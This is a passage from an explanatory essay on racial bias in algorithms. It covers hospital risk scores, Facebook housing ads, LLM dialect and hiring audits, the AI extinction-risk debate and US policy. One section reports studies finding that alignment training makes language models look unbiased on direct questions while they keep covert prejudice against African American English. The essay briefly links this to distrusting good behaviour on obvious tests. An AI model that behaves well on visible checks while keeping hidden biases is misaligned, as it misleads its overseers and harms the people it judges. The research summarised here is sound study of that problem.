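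Technological benevolence describes products sold as remedies. In a talk on *Race After Technology*, Benjamin gives the example of Promise, a company backed by the rapper Jay-Z that offers an alternative to jail before trial. It tracks people by app and GPS, which she says makes it easier to lock them up again. Compared with the old system, tracking may benefit people who would otherwise be in a cell, but it leaves those who would have gone home worse off. Benjamin does not say how many people fall into each group. In the same talk, she approves of Appolition, an app that turned users' spare change into bail money and had raised more than $137,000 and freed at least 40 people.

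Benjamin objects to calling failures like the Malcolm X one "glitches", because the word suggests a passing accident. She treats them as signals of how a system normally works. This is a good reason to investigate an error but not enough to explain it. The software presumably applied a rule that reads an X after a name as a Roman numeral. The mistake shows that nobody had caught this case, but not who was on the team. As with Noble's search results, the question is whether similar errors recur, and they do in the face-recognition tests.

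### How cost stood in for need

The best-measured example of the New Jim Code comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that helped a large hospital choose patients for extra care. Without using race, the software scored patients by the likely cost of their treatment, assuming that sicker people cost more to treat.

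In the hospital's records, Black patients cost on average about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less access to care, and some had reason to distrust it. The software scored patients by predicted cost, so it tended to give Black patients lower scores than white patients who were just as ill. A check of its cost predictions would have found little wrong, because they were about equally accurate for both groups.

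The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

Obermeyer and colleagues first simulated replacing healthier white patients above the selection cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They then trained new models on the same records, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group when the models predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

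| Method | Black share of patients selected |
|---|---|
| Software in use | 17.7% |
| Simulation that swapped in sicker Black patients | 46.5% |
| New model predicting cost | 14.1% |
| New model predicting active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The choice of target mattered greatly even though race was never an input. Recorded illness is also a proxy for need, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the new target would still have understated their need.

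Benjamin's commentary on the study, *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), appeared in the same journal. In her talk on *Race After Technology*, she summarises its argument that indifference to social reality can do more harm than malice. The study is good evidence that indifference does harm, but it did not compare indifference with malice. She also calls race neutrality "a deadly force", which goes further than the study, because it examined who qualified for a programme and did not count deaths.

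The software's maker cooperated with the researchers and confirmed the bias in national data on about 3.7 million patients. A new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced one measure of the bias by 84 per cent. New York regulators wrote to the maker's parent company, UnitedHealth, soon after the study came out. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

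### The dispute over Jim Crow

The most developed criticism of the Jim Crow comparison is James Forman Jr.'s response to Alexander. Forman, a legal scholar, shares her opposition to mass imprisonment, but in *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration* (2012) he argues that the analogy obscures too much. It draws attention to drug offences, although far more prisoners are serving time for violent ones. It largely leaves out white prisoners and the Black voters and officials who supported harsh sentences. It also neglects class, since Jim Crow humiliated Black doctors as well as labourers, while prison mainly affects the poor. Forman worries that the comparison makes people forget how bad Jim Crow was.

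Several of these objections also apply to Benjamin. Segregation was open, and the police enforced it. The hospital software was a private product whose maker helped correct it after researchers found the fault. Calling both Jim Crow risks obscuring the difference between a state that excludes people on purpose and a company that picks a bad target for its software to predict. The label also covers many things. Benjamin says that some readers find her book "all over the place" and would like a table that sorts technologies by type.

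Benjamin answers that she is trying to connect cases people usually keep apart, such as a soap dispenser that does not respond to dark skin and police use of face recognition. More broadly, she argues that racist control changes its institutional form, so we should not expect a successor to look like the original. Alexander had likewise discussed the limits of her own analogy. Benjamin's argument answers the complaint that the New Jim Code lacks segregation's open hostility, because the hiding of that hostility is part of what she describes. But it does not help anyone decide which cases are serious, and measurements like Obermeyer's are more useful for that than the name "New Jim Code".

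### Technological redlining and the case against Meta

Noble uses "technological redlining" to describe digital decisions that reinforce oppressive social relations and amount to new forms of racial profiling. Related terms are older. In 1994, American civil rights and consumer groups accused telephone companies of "electronic redlining" for planning new networks that bypassed poor and minority districts. In the *Book Review Symposium* on Noble's book, the geographer James Thatcher cites his 2012 article on "teleological red-lining", the way reliance on digital maps limits the places people come to know. He admits he had concentrated on class and neglected race and gender. Chris Gilliard and Hugh Culik used "digital redlining" in 2016 to describe college internet policies that gave poorer students less access to information.

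Facebook's advertising tools allowed an almost literal form of redlining. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica bought a housing-related advertisement and excluded users whom Facebook had grouped as having African American, Asian American or Hispanic "affinity". When the US housing department charged the company with discrimination in 2019, it said that advertisers could also exclude an area by drawing a red line around it on a map. Removing those options would not have been enough, because Facebook's software also chose which eligible users saw an advertisement. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that this software could skew the audience by race even when the advertiser had targeted everyone alike.

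The Justice Department sued Meta, formerly Facebook, in June 2022 and settled the same day. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and gave up a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build a system to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people who see a housing advertisement and everyone eligible to see it. The correction therefore relies on estimates of race, which a colour-blind system would leave out. Court supervision was due to last until 27 June 2026.

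In this case people lost the chance to hear about a home, and a regulator could count who had seen what. The search results for "black girls" that Noble studied demeaned people but didn't deny them anything specific. In a 2017 lecture, *The Trouble with Bias*, the researcher Kate Crawford separated harms of allocation, in which a system withholds something, from harms of representation, in which it degrades a group's image. Noble's term "technological redlining" covers both without distinguishing them.

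Demeaning images and the denial of resources can overlap. An advertisement suggesting that a job applicant has an arrest record is demeaning and could also prevent the applicant from getting a job. Historical redlining also marked some neighbourhoods as not worth living in. But the two harms call for different evidence and different remedies. Meta could adjust who saw an advertisement until the proportions came closer, whereas any pornography at all would have made Google's page unacceptable for a child searching for "black girls". "Redlining" is the right word when a system withholds a home, a loan or a service. Noble's other term, "algorithmic oppression", fits the images better.

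## Disputes with engineers, AI-safety researchers and the US government

### Can engineers correct the problem?

In June 2020 an image spread on Twitter in which a program for sharpening blurred photographs had turned Barack Obama into a white man. Stinson's *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) quotes the response of Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." ML, or machine learning, is software that learns patterns from examples. LeCun pointed out that the program had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

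Timnit Gebru, co-author of the *Gender Shades* study and then co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." LeCun replied that he had meant only this one program, and he named other sources of bias, including a model's design and the goal it is trained to meet. Their views were closer than the quarrel suggested, but Gebru was also asking who builds these systems and what they are for, which LeCun's list mostly leaves out. For example, training on balanced photographs would not have stopped British police from choosing a setting that produced more false matches.

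Stinson, a philosopher, argues that an algorithm can be biased even when its data are sound. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no errors, and the bias came from using alphabetical order. The same year, British officials replaced cancelled school-leaving exams with a model that relied heavily on each school's past results, so it could not predict a top grade for any pupil at a school that had never produced one.

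Stinson's examples refute the view that only data can be biased, but engineers can still correct some of the biases in algorithms. For example, k-means is a standard method that sorts data into clusters by keeping points close to the centre of their cluster. When one group is large and spread out and another is small and distant, the method can put both centres in the large group, leaving the small one without its own. Computer scientists fixed this by changing the quantity the method minimises. Obermeyer's team had made a similar change to the hospital software. In both cases, somebody first had to decide that the old goal was unfair.

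### Prejudice that survives safety training

Developers first train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to predict text. They then train it further, often on human ratings, to be helpful and inoffensive. This second stage, called alignment, is their main remedy for racist output.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested how thoroughly the remedy had worked in 12 models, including GPT-4, the newest. They gave each model texts in African American English, one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or in standard American English, and asked about the speaker without mentioning race. The adjectives the models associated with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans researchers had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models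 also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in a hypothetical murder case.

When asked directly about African Americans, the two models trained on human feedback gave only positive adjectives. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that this training had hidden the prejudice without removing it. They also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results. The models are close to a textbook case of Benjamin's New Jim Code, because the training made them look fairer while leaving the old stereotypes intact.

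Those models are now old, but the pattern has persisted. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about self-introductions. When an introduction was in African American English, the models rated its writer hireable 31 percentage points less often on average, and all 19 showed a gap. Sixteen also rated the writer less intelligent. However, the test used only 15 introductions, which Törnberg constructed by systematically applying a list of dialect features. Real applicants may use fewer of these features, and Hofmann and colleagues found that denser dialect produced stronger stereotypes.

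Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 2,019 tweets written in African American English, and a standard English translation of each, on 12 traits. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, they report that the gaps between the two versions' ratings generally grew when a model saw both together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Employers usually compare applicants, so tests that show a model one text at a time may understate the bias. The researchers also retrained a Llama model to give both versions the same score, which narrowed the gap for about half the traits but widened it for others.

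*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports much smaller effects. Abdullah and Orji measured how likely ten models were to describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate with particular adjectives. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both made negative words more likely, but the shifts were only modestly larger than those from trivial changes, such as whether the person liked red or blue. Negative words were less likely with standard Nigerian English than with standard American English. The models therefore seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to race, which supports the Black feminist case for studying class alongside race. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, so the result needs to be repeated with sentences written by people.

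Alignment itself may be part of the problem. It often relies on a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less well on African American texts, by 4 per cent on average, and often scored those texts lower than equivalent ones in mainstream white English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also cites estimates that African American English makes up only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major training datasets.

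Engineers have also made some progress with dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity as it runs so that it stops "correcting" the dialect into standard English. The method produced about twice the improvement of the best alternative. It helps people who write in the dialect by making a model better at continuing in it, but the test did not cover the model's judgements about their character.

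### Hiring tests that favour Black and female candidates

Tests that signal race by name, or state it outright, often give the opposite result. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the résumé experiment that Benjamin retells. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications to real job advertisements and asked whether to call each candidate. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, by up to 3 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* describes a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 is the only model from the older generation.

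Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) come closer to establishing a cause in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating each candidate's race, sex and disability. Aligned models selected Black candidates 8 per cent more often than otherwise identical white ones, and women 13 per cent more often than men. In earlier experiments, human employers had given Black candidates 32 per cent fewer positive responses than white candidates. Wang and colleagues also compared ten models before and after alignment, and found that alignment had increased the advantages for Black and female candidates about fivefold. Disabled candidates were selected less often than non-disabled ones, and alignment more than doubled this disadvantage.

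Other audits differ on who gains. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises a test by An and colleagues with more than 360,000 résumés, in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. Intersectional analysis is meant to detect such combined effects of race and gender, although here the effect disadvantaged Black men. Wang and colleagues looked for an interaction between race and gender and found none. The 2026 paper also cites a 2024 audit of software that matches résumés to jobs, which favoured white names in 85 per cent of comparisons.

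The engineers' best evidence is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Adding realistic details to a hiring task, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 per cent, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not remove the gaps. The researchers then found and neutralised the models' internal signals for race and sex. This reduced the gaps in every scenario they tested, to under 1 per cent in most cases, and largely preserved the models' performance. The method's weakness is that engineers have to know which signal to look for.

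These results contradict the claim that automated systems reproduce existing hierarchies, if the claim is that they always do. A Black applicant whose race shows only in a name may do better with many of these models than with the average human employer. If defenders of the critique treat both the dialect penalty and a preference for Black names as proof of the hierarchy, no result could count against the critique.

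The evidence is still consistent with a narrower claim, that a system's treatment of people depends on which harms its developers noticed. In Törnberg's tests, the same 19 models that marked down African American English rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3 points on average. He suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors could easily see and missed the bias based on dialect. He did not examine how developers trained the models, so this remains a guess. Wang and colleagues offer some support for it. They found that the safety data for one family of models contained less discussion of the treatment of disabled people than of women or racial minorities. Törnberg's explanation also resembles Noble's account of Google repairing the searches that critics had publicised and leaving others alone.

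None of these tests tracked whether real applicants were hired. They show what a model would recommend, and an employer may add other filters or ignore the advice. But people may rarely ignore it. In another experiment that *Linguistic Triggers* cites, participants screening résumés with a biased AI followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

### Brock and Black life online

André Brock, the friend who told Noble to search for "black girls", argues in *Distributed Blackness* (2020) that scholars of race and technology too often study Black people's internet use only as a response to oppression or as resistance to it. This approach leaves out jokes, gossip, flirting and arguments about television unless someone can find a political purpose in them.

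Brock borrows the term "libidinal economy" for the feelings and desires that drive what people do, as distinct from their material interests. His main example is Black Twitter, the loose network of people who used the site's hashtags and short messages for wordplay and call-and-response. He thinks the pleasure they took in this needs no further justification. A scholar who writes about Black users only when racism affects them treats the rest of their lives as not worth knowing about.

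Brock doesn't think technology is neutral. He writes about Blackbird, a 2008 web browser designed for African Americans, whose critics asked why anyone needed a Black browser. He replies that ordinary browsers already assume a white user, an argument very close to Browne's idea of prototypical whiteness. He differs from Noble, Benjamin and Browne mainly over what else a study of race and technology should include.

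Their work is only a partial answer to him. Browne's dark sousveillance and Benjamin's praise for the bail app Appolition both concern resistance, so they confirm his description. Noble gets closer to everyday life when she interviews Kandis, a hair salon owner, but the salon is in her book because the review site Yelp harmed its business. One reason the business suffered there was that Kandis's Black customers did not want to announce online where they were.

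A better defence is that Noble was explaining a search engine and Brock a culture, and that each needs the other's evidence. When Noble told The Markup that search engines had overlooked many Black communities online, she was assuming the kind of online life Brock describes. Black Twitter, in turn, grew on a site owned by a company. Its users enjoyed the site but had no say when Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and changed how it worked, and many of them left.

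### Do warnings of catastrophe hide present harms?

Some AI-safety researchers fear that advanced AI could escape human control and kill enormous numbers of people. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics of algorithmic bias think these warnings benefit the companies that build AI.

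Noble wrote in 2018 that artificial intelligence would "become a major human rights issue in the twenty-first century", by which she meant the unequal treatment that her book documents. Benjamin's *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (2024), an essay in a series on the legacies of eugenics, argues that AI's evangelists present their self-interest as concern for humanity.

Gebru made the case most recently in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview after she won a Right Livelihood Award. She says that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market their products as "superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She argues that they also lobby to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules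 meant to restrain it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and AI weapons to the neglected problems.

An executive can profit from a true warning, so the motive Gebru describes does not settle whether the danger is real. Some of the people giving the warning do not run companies. One is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. People had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it would crowd out discussion of human rights. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he replied that public debate has to cover both.

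Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument, that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from present harms, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

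This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one danger at a time. But Gebru's charge is about lobbying, and a survey of newspaper readers cannot show how legislators spend their time or whom they consult. In a 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI policy, compared policy, funding and online interest before and after the surge in warnings, and found little sign that attention to present harms had fallen. Such trends are suggestive, but they can't show how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings.

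The two camps also share a technical problem. Hofmann and colleagues found models that gave acceptable answers to direct questions about race but still showed the prejudice those answers seemed to rule out. Safety researchers worried about dangerous models have the same reason to distrust good behaviour on an obvious test.

### The order against "woke AI"

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, treats correcting bias in AI as a form of distortion. Its definition of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" in AI covers the suppression of facts about race or sex, the manipulation of how groups appear in a model's output, discrimination, and the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order thus presents two of the ideas on which Noble, Benjamin and Browne depend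 as threats to reliable AI.

The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model could still explain Crenshaw's argument to someone who asked. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

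The order's rationale is based on real failures. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people as America's founders and as Vikings, and Google admitted that its attempt to show a range of people had gone wrong. The hiring tests are stronger evidence than any the order offers. If alignment makes a model prefer a Black candidate to an otherwise identical white one, the white candidate has a legitimate complaint, and Gao and colleagues say that a preference in either direction is unfair.

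The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, answered that the order would push companies to abandon work on reducing bias, making their models less accurate and more harmful. It also objected to the government using contracts to control models' output. The dialect results support the first point, because a developer who stopped looking for racial bias would leave that penalty in place. Developers can't achieve neutrality by skipping alignment either. Wang and colleagues' unaligned models showed little racial preference, but qualifications also had almost no effect on their output.

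Requiring "truth-seeking" does not settle the dispute either, because an accurate system can still be unfair. The hospital software that Obermeyer studied predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, yet it was unfair. People may dispute whether to call this systemic racism, which is an interpretation, but the difference in illness between the Black and white patients it selected was measured. A rule that made engineers wary of looking for such differences would make their systems less truthful.

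### Disparate impact and state law in late 2026

In April 2025 Trump had already ordered agencies to stop prioritising enforcement of disparate impact, the doctrine Moore relied on in her case against Hughes Helicopters. He argued that it presumes discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes and so pushes employers to take race into account. The federal employment commission then moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

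A president cannot repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue under it without the government's help. The main test is a suit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants for many large companies. A federal court in California allowed disparate impact claims to proceed in 2024. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a judge ruled that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

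Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of important automated systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". In another order in December 2025, Trump claimed that the law might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and Colorado repealed and replaced the law on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Two months later, a federal proposal against state AI laws still cited the repealed law, Sequeira reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

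Colorado's replacement AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as focused less on the technology than on its results. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for 26 October. Mills (2026) wrote that month, in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, that enforcement was still suspended because of xAI's suit. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have asked for more time to comply.

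Illinois has gone further with a law on AI in employment, which AI Law Tracker lists as in effect since 1 January 2026. The law forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use postal codes as a proxy for such a group. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. But an audit that varied only the names on résumés could pass many of the models Törnberg tested without revealing how they treat African American English.
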